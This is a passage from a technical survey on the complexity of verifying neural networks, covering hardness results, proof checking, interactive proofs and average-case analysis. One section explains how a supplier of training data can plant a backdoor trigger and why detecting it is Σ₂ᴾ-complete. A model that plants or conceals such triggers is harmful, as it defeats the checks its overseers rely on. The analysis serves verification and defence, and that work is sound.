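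*Iterated Narrow Networks* reaches the same conclusion at width 4 by a different argument, for networks with several inputs. It also covers smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as the sigmoid function. Verifying networks that use these functions is NP-complete at width 6, even if the verifier only has to distinguish cases where some output comes within δ of the target region from cases where every output stays more than 2δ away.

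### Approximate answers

Approximating a network's largest output is also hard in the worst case. The modified version of Wurm's network described earlier has a largest output of 1 if a formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is correct to within any factor must be 0 when the true maximum is 0 and positive when it is 1, so it distinguishes the two cases. Froese and colleagues show that approximation remains hard with one hidden layer, and that having few inputs helps no more than it does for exact verification.

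For robustness, the natural quantity to approximate is r₀, the size of the smallest input change that alters the label. Weng and colleagues measured size by ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input values, and proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate r₀ to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for networks with n units. This factor grows slowly, from about 5.6 for 300 units to 13.7 for a million.

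Adding one unit to Wurm's network gives a larger factor. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, the modified network adds ReLU(x₁ − 500v) to the count M and compares the sum with m − ½. If the formula is satisfiable, the label changes at a corner of the cube, at an ℓ₁ distance of v/2 from the centre. If it is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1, so the label changes only when x₁ is greater than 500v. The two distances from the centre differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and replacing 500 with a larger constant can make the factor arbitrarily large.

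Unless P = NP, the lower bound β from a polynomial-time certification method therefore cannot always be within a fixed factor of r₀. It can still be close to r₀ on a particular network.

### Properties that may be harder than NP

All the properties so far ask about every input to a fixed network. Questions of other kinds can belong to larger complexity classes.

| Question | Complexity | Would P = NP make it polynomial? |
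|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed ReLU network have a given property? | coNP-complete | yes |
| Does some trigger work on every input? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | yes |
| Can weights within given ranges make the network unsafe? | ∃ℝ-complete | unknown |
| Does a finite-precision network meet a bit-vector specification? | PSPACE-complete | unknown |
| Can a network reach a bad state within T repetitions, with T written in binary? | NEXP-complete | no |
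| Does a certain type of transformer accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete | no |
| Can a network reach a bad state after any number of repetitions? | undecidable | no |

**Backdoors.** An attacker who supplies training data may plant a trigger, such as a small pattern that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether there is a trigger that works for all inputs. Wurm proves that when the trigger's values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which covers questions of this "there is ... for all" form. Checking one proposed trigger is an ordinary verification problem, but there may be exponentially many triggers to check. A polynomial number of calls to a perfect robustness verifier would not be enough unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely.

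The proof does not work for triggers with continuous values, because an attacker could choose ½, which makes a variable and its negation both false in Wurm's network. Other security properties are no harder to check than ordinary verification properties. For example, checking that a network's output never depends on a private part of its input is coNP-complete.

**Uncertain weights.** Verification becomes harder when hardware faults can change the weights, because the network then multiplies unknowns together. For example, if u and v are unknown weights in successive layers, the input 1 becomes u·v. Requiring u = v and u·v = 2 forces both to be √2, which has no finite decimal expansion. The short witness that places verification in coNP is therefore no longer available.

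Wurm proves that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains NP. The result holds even if every unit outputs its weighted sum without applying ReLU, although such a network is linear and easy to verify when its weights are fixed. It also holds if each weight is confined to a very short interval.

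**Finite precision.** Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed verification in this arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual binary digits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Rounding leaves only finitely many inputs, but 3,072 values of 32 bits each still allow 2⁹⁸³⁰⁴ combinations.

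### Networks that run in a loop

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a simple version in which a network of width 4 receives its own output as its next input. The verification problem is to decide whether any starting point in a region ever leads to a bad state.

The difficulty depends on whether there is a time limit and how it is written. If the limit T is written in unary, as T strokes, the size of the instance grows with the number of steps and the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, 40 digits are enough for a trillion steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is defined like NP, except that the witness and the time to check it may be exponential in the size of the instance. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every instance correctly,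 however long it runs.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory in the base-4 digits of two numbers, uses a third for intermediate results, and uses a fourth to permanently flag any starting point that turns out to contain invalid digits. Predicting whether the network reaches a chosen state then means predicting whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This result holds even for a single fixed network if the starting point can vary.

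This requires numbers with unlimited digits. A real controller that stores four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so it must eventually repeat a state, and an algorithm can in principle check whether it reaches a bad state before then.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, accept texts of any length. In 2025, Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin proved that verification is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified type of transformer in which each position attends to only one other. This means the problem is among the hardest that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory.

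Mathematicians have proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXP-complete or EXPSPACE-complete problems. NEXP and EXPSPACE both include every problem that can be solved in exponential time, including some that provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a program of length n, given its own text as input, answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. A computer can decide this in exponential time by running the program.

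Suppose some polynomial-time program P could decide this. Let D be a program that runs P and gives the opposite answer, with enough unused text added to its code that it finishes within 2ⁿ steps. Given its own text, D answers "yes" exactly when P predicts that it won't, so P is wrong about D.

Certification can still succeed where a complete verifier is impossible. If every state in a safe set leads to another state in the set, a controlled machine that starts in the set never leaves it. Checking one application of the network from every state in the set is therefore enough to guarantee safety for an unlimited number of steps. Ferlez and Shoukry adapted their algorithm to check this condition and tested it on a simulated system controlled by a two-level lattice network. For a lattice network with few inputs, the check takes only polynomial time. If a particular set fails the check, the method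 gives no answer, because the machine may still be safe.

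## Proofs supplied by someone else

So far, the program that issues a guarantee has also had to find the proof, but different people can do these two jobs. A developer with a data centre could spend a month searching for a proof that a network has some property, then send it to a regulator, who checks it on a laptop. The regulator doesn't need to trust the developer or know how the search worked. The proof only has to be short enough to send and quick enough to check.

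### The length of a proof

When a property is false, there is always a counterexample that is short and quick to check. A proof that a property is true must cover every input in the region, and if such proofs were always short and quick to check, NP would equal coNP.

Unlike P versus NP, which is about how long it takes to find an answer, NP versus coNP is about whether a short proof exists, however long it takes to find. Factoring illustrates the difference. A 3-SAT formula can express that a whole number N has a divisor between 2 and k, because multiplication is a computation on binary digits. Wurm's reduction turns this formula into a network and a property that is true exactly when N has no such divisor. When the property is true, the prime factors of N prove it. For N = 91 and k = 6, the proof is 91 = 7 × 13. A checker rebuilds the network from N and k, multiplies the factors, and confirms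 that they are prime (which takes polynomial time) and greater than 6.

If N is the product of two 300-digit primes and k has 200 digits, a laptop can still check the proof quickly, but nobody has published a practical way to find the factors on today's computers. Every true property in this family has a short proof, whether or not NP = coNP, but finding one may be infeasible.

If NP ≠ coNP, no proof system with a polynomial-time checker has short proofs of all true properties. Like P ≠ NP, this assumption doesn't imply that any particular network lacks a short proof, because one could add the network's true property to the system as an axiom. But a regulator would have no reason to accept that axiom.

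Within a fixed proof system, however, researchers can prove that particular statements need long proofs. Resolution, for example, has a single rule, which derives (b or c) from (a or b) and (not a or c). Applying it until it produces an empty clause proves that a formula is unsatisfiable. For the eight-clause formula this takes seven steps, which reduce the eight clauses to four, then two, then the empty clause. By Wurm's rounding argument, the same seven steps prove that the network's output never exceeds 7.

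The pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. Counting shows at once that this is impossible, but *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) cites the formulas as a family whose shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially. A verifier that produces an enormous proof may therefore simply be using a poor method of reasoning.

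### Proof trees

Some neural network verifiers already write out proofs. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, splits a problem into cases and rules them out with linear programming. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it records its run as a tree, which it builds as it works. The root is the original problem, and each split adds two branches. When Marabou finds no counterexample, each leaf is a case that it ruled out.

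Bollig's small network needs only one split. On the unit square, its output is v = x₂ + y, where y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is always below 1.1, but the triangle relaxation cannot prove this because it allows outputs up to 1.5. A counterexample would have v ≥ 1.1.

- If the unit is inactive, y = 0. The output equation says that x₂ + y − v = 0. But x₂ is at most 1 and v is at least 1.1, so the left side is at most −0.1.
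- If the unit is active, y = x₁ − x₂, or x₁ − x₂ − y = 0. Adding this to the output equation gives x₁ − v = 0. But x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is again at most −0.1.

Both cases are impossible, so the property holds. The proof needs to record only the split and, for each leaf, the number to multiply each equation by before adding them. Here, every multiplier is 1. The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac et al., 2022) adapts the lemma so that Marabou can construct the multipliers while it solves each case.

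The checker confirms that the two branches of each split cover every possibility and adds up the equations at each leaf, without having to solve linear programs or choose where to split. Checking one leaf is quick, but there may be a great many leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. For a network with 137 ReLU units and two equations per unit, a leaf holds about 274 multipliers, or 2 kilobytes at eight bytes each. If every branch has 20 splits, the tree has about a million leaves and takes up more than 2 gigabytes.

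Checking also catches errors in the verifier. In the tests by Isac and colleagues, Marabou classified 113 properties as true, but the checker rejected 77 leaves of the resulting trees because the multipliers didn't produce a contradiction. The likely cause was rounding error. A rejected leaf leaves that case unproven, though the property may still be true.

The original checker was an ordinary C++ program that rounded numbers, so it could also make mistakes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it sound in the same system. The proof works up the tree from the leaves. No leaf contains a solution, and any solution at a split would also be a solution in one of its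 branches, so there is none at the root.

They tested the checker on a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and on one that steers a robot.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs that Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs in the comparison (under 5 MB) | 276 | 180 |
| Average time to find a proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time to check it, original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
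| Average time to check it, verified checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof in the comparison. The original checker was hundreds of times faster than the search, but the verified checker took more than four times as long as the search. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to exact arithmetic and partly to simple data structures, and they expect better engineering to reduce it. The test is weak evidence about hard cases because they chose benchmarks that Marabou could solve quickly, switched off some of its optimisations and left out the 50 largest proofs.

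Solvers for logical formulas have been producing proofs for longer than neural network verifiers have, and on much harder problems. According to Czerner and colleagues, these solvers' proofs of unsatisfiability can take up hundreds of gigabytes and, in extreme cases, hundreds of terabytes.

### Interactive proofs

A regulator with a laptop could not store a proof of that size. In an interactive proof, the regulator's program (the checker) sends a series of random questions to the developer's program (the prover) instead of receiving the whole proof. The checker runs in polynomial time, while the prover may use unlimited computing power and may give false answers. The checker always accepts a true statement if the prover follows the protocol, and it has only a tiny probability of accepting a false one, whatever the prover does.

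In 1992, Adi Shamir completed the proof that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). Since PSPACE contains coNP, a powerful enough prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true property of a ReLU network, even if NP ≠ coNP and the property has no short conventional proof.

The method translates a formula into a polynomial. Take the unsatisfiable formula (a or b) and (not a) and (not b). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial

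P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b)

equals 1 if an assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The sum of P over all four assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments. The prover claims that this number is 0, and the exchange proceeds as follows.

1. The prover computes P(a, 0) + P(a, 1) and sends the result, a − a². The checker confirms that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 0.
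2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 5. The polynomial gives 5 − 25 = −20, so the prover must now show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends P(5, b), which is −20 + 36b − 16b². Its values at 0 and 1 are −20 and 0, which add up to −20 as required.
4. The checker picks a random value for b, say 3, and the polynomial gives −56. The checker then computes P(5, 3) from the formula itself and gets (−7)(−4)(−2) = −56, so it accepts.

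If the formula were satisfiable, the true sum would not be 0, and the prover would have to send a false polynomial to pass the check in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so at a random value of a, the false polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong number. The prover then needs another false polynomial to match that number, and the checker's own calculation at the end reveals the error. To keep the numbers short, both programs work modulo a prime, which must exceed 2ⁿ for n variables so that a nonzero count cannot become 0. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the probability that the checker accepts a false proof is at most about 3 in 10²⁶.

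The checker handles only one short polynomial per variable, but to produce the first polynomial directly, the prover must sum 2⁹⁹ terms, one for each assignment to the other 99 variables.

Czerner and colleagues point out that no protocol can make the prover run in polynomial time in every case unless NP is contained in BPP. Running such a prover and the checker on the same computer would give a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for a coNP-complete problem. Interactive proofs therefore shift the exponential work from the regulator to the developer.

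The prover can still do much better than brute force on many formulas. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues built a prover on binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store logical functions, and kept the probability of error below 1 in 10 billion. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues built another on the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960 method that repeatedly applies resolution. They see no practical use for their protocol yet, because modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam.

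In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) describe a newer protocol that can handle any resolution proof. It uses two provers that must not communicate with each other. On the larger formulas they tried, their checker was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional one, but the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver needed to find the proof. The formulas had at most 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. They also left out one of the protocol's two tests, so their checker does not verify that the prover's data is in the right format. The protocol does not yet work with DRAT, a more powerful proof format that modern solvers use.

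Neural networks would be much harder. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked have about 13,000 weights each. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes up to about 1,000 one-bit additions, so directly translating one network into a formula could require about 13 million one-bit additions, each with several clauses.

### Explanations in place of proofs

Another approach is to accept something weaker than a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, bases its version on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC formulated a precise conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

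The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has the relevant property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each output would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,000 outputs should end that way. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still produce no such outputs, such as the one that flips every bit, but in that case the reason is obvious.

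According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and behaves as follows:

- for every circuit with the property, it accepts some advice of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random circuits, it accepts no advice at all.

This relaxes the worst-case requirement only for circuits that lack the property. The checker may accept some of these, as long as those it accepts are rare among random circuits, but it must still accept every circuit that has the property, however contrived. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

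The equivalence holds because deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-complete. To encode a formula, build a circuit that reads an assignment and leaves the last n bits alone if the assignment satisfies the formula, but flips them all if it doesn't. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its assignment satisfies the formula. So the circuit has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable", apparently by mistake.)

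Neyman describes a kind of circuit that the checker might wrongly accept. It leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none do is about 1/e, or 37%. The checker must accept every such circuit that has the property. Circuits without the property have the same visible structure, so the checker will probably accept many of them too.

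The checker is therefore not sound, and what it accepts is not a certificate in the sense of step (4). Its error rate is low on random circuits, but training and deliberate design produce circuits or networks that are far from random. ARC wants such explanations for other purposes, including estimating how often a network will fail in rare situations.

The conjecture is unproven. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers say they expect NP ≠ coNP. They consider 99% much easier to reach than 100%, because a checker with the 99% target can reject any circuit that looks random. Neyman adds that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC's evidence for it is mostly intuition, plus experiments in which small circuits with the property always had an obvious structure that explained the property. Neyman suspects that if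 the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

When Neyman published the post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time, though its other research still relied partly on the belief that the conjecture was true. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal, adopted in 2025, of learning more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs.

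### Machine-checked proofs about software

Ordinary software shows that proofs can be found even when no general method exists. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever crash, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Yet in October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. These proofs are only weak evidence that similar ones are possible for neural networks. Programmers write code in parts that they can reason about, and a proof can follow that reasoning, but training gives a network no such reasoning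 to follow. The proofs also cover only inputs under 64 megabytes on a simplified model of a computer, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, so they don't address the unlimited inputs that make the general problem undecidable. Finally, "the program does not crash" is easy to define, but nobody knows how to write a specification for many of the things people want from a neural network. This matters because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec*.

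## Average-case and smoothed hardness

Average-case complexity is the study of how hard a problem is on instances drawn at random. Average running time is a poor measure of this, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2008). Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every instance of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all 2ⁿ instances are equally likely, the bad one adds only about one step to the average. On a slower type of machine that squares every running time, the bad instance takes 2²ⁿ steps and adds about 2ⁿ to the average. The same algorithm would count as fast on one machine and exponential on the other. The median is no better, because it can be small even if the algorithm takes exponential time on 30% of instances.

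Leonid Levin's definition, from 1986, avoids both problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every T,

the probability that it takes more than T steps is at most p(n)/Tᶜ.

This definition allows slow instances, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. The algorithm in the example meets it on both machines, with c = 1 on the first and c = ½ on the second.

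Average-case complexity theory pairs each problem with a probability distribution over its instances. A claim about "typical networks" is therefore vague until someone specifies a distribution, such as networks with random weights or those that a particular training program produces. The distribution must also cover the property being verified, including the size of ε.

For one peculiar distribution, also due to Levin, the average case is as hard as the worst case. It gives an instance a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ if its shortest description has K bits. Suppose an algorithm A fails on at least one instance of size n. The description "the first instance of size n on which A fails" then takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed number for A's code. That instance therefore has a probability of at least 1 over a polynomial in n, and A fails with at least that probability on an instance drawn from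 the distribution.

No polynomial-time program can draw instances from that distribution, so theorists usually consider only samplable distributions, those whose instances can be generated by a polynomial-time program with access to random numbers. Training from random initial weights is such a program, so the theory covers trained networks.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are and whether cryptography is possible, and nobody knows which one we live in.

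| World | P = NP? | NP problems hard on average? | One-way functions? | Public-key encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | yes | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | no | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | no | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | no | yes | yes | yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Public-key encryption lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key.

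Heuristica poses a problem for step (4). *The Observer World* (2026) describes it as a world where P ≠ NP, but every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds on almost all instances from any samplable distribution. Step (3) is true there, yet for each training program, some polynomial-time verifier would succeed on almost every network the program produces.

As far as anyone knows, Heuristica, a world where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average, is possible. A proof from P ≠ NP alone that networks from some training program are hard to verify on average would rule it out, and nobody has found one. Lance Fortnow makes this point informally in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), where he says that P ≠ NP could coexist with satisfiability solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

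A good reason to doubt that we live in Heuristica is that no cryptography would be secure there. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that encryption and electronic signatures both require one-way functions, which in turn require NP problems that are hard on average. The success of today's solvers is only weak evidence for Heuristica. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good tools exist for many practical instances of satisfiability and other NP-complete problems, but in Heuristica such tools would also have to break codes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, predicts that AI will find algorithms that break cryptosystems now in use. That would show that those systems were badly chosen, but one-way functions could still exist.

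Ruling out Heuristica would not show that trained networks are hard to verify. The hard instances might all be networks that encode problems such as code-breaking puzzles, and training on photographs might never produce such networks.

### Why worst-case hardness does not carry over

For some problems, hardness in the worst case does imply hardness on average. One is computing the permanent of an n × n matrix M modulo a prime p larger than n + 1. Suppose a program computes it correctly for 99% of matrices. Pick a random matrix R and ask the program for the permanents of

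M + R, M + 2R, …, M + (n + 1)R.

Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own, so the program is probably right about it. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the n + 1 answers determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of M. A 10 × 10 matrix takes 11 calls, and there is at least an 89% chance that all of them are right. A program that works on most matrices can therefore be used to compute the permanent of any matrix.

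No one knows a worst-case to average-case reduction for an NP-complete problem. In 2003, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that if one exists and chooses all its queries before seeing any answers, then coNP is contained in NP/poly and the polynomial hierarchy collapses. NP/poly is NP with one extra hint for each instance size, so unsatisfiable formulas would have short proofs that a checker with the right hint could verify. Most theorists think coNP is not contained in NP/poly. Holenstein and Künzler reworked the proof in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013).

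The idea is easier to follow in an earlier, more limited version by Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in which each call follows the same distribution D. Suppose the hint says that 30% of instances from D have the answer "yes". To convince a checker that a formula is unsatisfiable, a prover runs the reduction many times with random numbers supplied by the checker, producing, say, 10,000 calls. The prover answers each call and attaches a witness to every "yes". It cannot invent witnesses, so it can only give a false answer by saying "no" when the truth is "yes". About 3,000 answers should be "yes", give or take a hundred, so the checker would notice a shortfall if more than a few hundred answers were false. Most runs therefore get correct answers, and the checker can trust the majority result.

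The theorem does not rule out reductions that use earlier answers to choose later calls, or reductions that examine the average-case program's code. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a weaker positive result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma, who showed that if NP is not contained in BPP, then for every efficient algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it often fails.

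The main idea is to turn the algorithm against itself. Let V be a deterministic polynomial-time program that looks for counterexamples in networks. If P ≠ NP, then for infinitely many n, this statement is true:

some instance of size n has a counterexample that V misses.

Let V be a polynomial-time verifier that searches for counterexamples, and consider the statement that V misses a counterexample on some instance of size n. This statement has a short witness, the instance and its counterexample, which can be checked by running V. Because the search for counterexamples is NP-complete, the statement can be translated into a new network and property that have a counterexample exactly when the statement is true. Suppose it is true, and run V on this new instance. If V finds a counterexample, decoding it gives an instance of size n that V gets wrong. If V finds nothing, V gets the new instance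 wrong. So anyone who has V's code can construct, in polynomial time, instances that V gets wrong. But each instance is built for V, and another verifier might solve it quickly, so the result does not give one distribution that is hard for all verifiers.

Research in 2026 has clarified the problem but has not solved it. Goldberg and colleagues study the corresponding question for the whole polynomial hierarchy, asking whether all its problems are easy in the worst case if they are all easy on average. Ruling out Heuristica would also settle this question, so answering it is a natural first step. The best partial answer is from Shuichi Hirahara, who showed in 2021 that if all these problems are easy on average, they have worst-case algorithms that take 2^O(n/log n) steps, only slightly faster than exhaustive search.

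The new theorem shows that the question is equivalent to one about data compression. The task is to distinguish strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that need a longer program even with more time. The longer time limit is a power of t in the easier version of the task, and t plus a polynomial in the length of the string in the harder version. The programs may call a subroutine that solves problems in the hierarchy. Worst-case and average-case easiness coincide for the hierarchy exactly when a fast algorithm for the easier version would guarantee one for the harder version.

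Goldberg and colleagues also show that many familiar proof methods cannot establish this. Those methods would still work if every program could call the same extra subroutine, whatever it computed, but with some subroutines the easier version is easy while the harder one is not. AI systems had not closed the gap either when OpenAI released a large set of results in October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science from that release, and none has a title about the average-case hardness of NP.

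### Noise in the weights

Smoothed analysis lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. It measures an algorithm's expected running time when an adversary picks the instance and random noise then perturbs its numbers. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice although it takes exponential time on some contrived examples. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used smoothed analysis to explain this by showing that a little noise removes the exponential slowdown.

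The same might have been true of neural networks, because some hardness proofs, such as those using Subset Sum or base-4 digits, depend on extremely precise weights, which noise would ruin.

Mojtaba Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that it does not ruin every hard network. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, each weight or bias w of the adversary's network becomes

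w + σZ,

where σ is the noise level and Z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The model then rounds the result to a fixed number of binary digits and cuts it off at −2 and 2. It leaves the region X and the threshold in the property unchanged.

The adversary's network again encodes a 3-SAT formula. The region is a cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1, and a literal has the value x or, if negated, 1 − x. If the literals of a clause have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, four ReLU units give the clause the value

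⅔[ReLU(q₁ − ½) + ReLU(q₂ − ½) + ReLU(q₃ − ½)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓).

When the inputs are 0 or 1 and k of a clause's literals are true, the first part equals k/3. The last unit subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1 and nothing otherwise, so the clause contributes ⅓ if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The output is the sum of these contributions over all clauses.

Fractional inputs never give a larger output than the assignment they round to, where each input rounds to 1 if it is at least ½ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment violates a clause, all three literals were at most ½ before rounding, so the first part is 0 and the clause contributes at most 0. For any other clause, ⅔ ReLU(q − ½) is at most q/3 for each literal value q, so the first part is at most (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3. The last unit subtracts the amount by which this average exceeds ⅓, which leaves at most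 ⅓. The largest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies.

So far, noise could still change the answer. In an unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses, some assignment may satisfy all but one. The network's largest output would then be only ⅓ below the satisfiable case, while the noise acts on millions of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish

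- formulas with an assignment that satisfies every clause, from
- formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

A tenth is close to the largest possible fraction, because a random assignment violates only one clause in eight on average. For a formula with m clauses, the largest output is now m/3, or 20m/60, in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second. The property to verify is "the output is at most 19m/60". In both cases the largest output is at least m/60 from this threshold, so the margin grows with the number of clauses.

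The effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than the margin if σ is small enough. Since the inputs lie between 0 and 1, changing one of a unit's incoming weights by δ changes its output by at most δ. The unit's outgoing weight is at most 2 even after the noise, so the network's output changes by at most 2δ. Adding up these limits for all the weights and biases gives at most 23m times the average change in a weight or bias. The theorem sets σ to 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and normal noise has an average size of about 0.8σ. The expected limit on the total change is therefore about 0.009m, compared with a margin of about 0.017m.

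Because the noise consists of many independent pieces, the total is rarely far from its expected value. Soltanalian proves that the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The construction uses at least 64 clauses (m ≥ 64), so the chance that the answer changes is at most 1 in 2,900.

Now suppose that some sound and complete verifier had a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network. It would give a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT:

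1. Convert the formula into one of Håstad's two kinds and build the network.
2. Add noise to the weights.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if it reports a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

The verifier runs out of time at most 1% of the time, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1% to the error probability. Including the small chance that the noise changes the answer, the algorithm errs less than 3% of the time, which would put NP in BPP. So if NP is not in BPP, no such verifier exists, even for networks with one hidden layer whose units have at most three inputs each.

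The same argument also limits certification. Suppose a sound polynomial-time method, which may answer "unknown", could certify at least two thirds of the noisy versions of every network whose property is true. It would usually issue a certificate for an unsatisfiable formula of Håstad's kind but almost never for a satisfiable one, because the noisy property is then almost always false. This too would put NP inside BPP.

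A noise level of 2⁻¹¹ is small, about the largest rounding error for a weight just above 1 in the 16-bit half-precision format. Soltanalian chose it to simplify the proof, and his experiments suggest that hard networks can tolerate much more noise. He combined up to 128 copies of the eight-clause formula, or of a satisfiable variant. At σ = 0.042, 86 times the level in the theorem, the answer stayed the same in 69.5% of cases with one copy and 99.1% with 128. At σ = 0.063, adding copies no longer brought the rate close to 100%.

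Another experiment shows why the margin has to grow. When only one copy was contradictory, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee failed half the time fell from about 0.001 with one copy in total to less than 0.00001 with 128, but that level barely changed when all the copies were contradictory.

The theorem covers every base network, including the worst. The adversary still chooses all the connections, and the noise perturbs only the weights. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. The theorem does rule out one optimistic explanation of verifiers' practical success, which is that hard networks need such precisely set weights that the slight randomness of real weights would always remove the hardness.

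### Networks with random weights

If the weights are entirely random, verifying local robustness is usually easy, because the answer is usually "not robust" and a counterexample is easy to find. Consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of n units, and one output, whose sign is the label. The hidden weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each output weight is +1/√n or −1/√n at random. The input x has length √d, so its values are typically around 1 in size.

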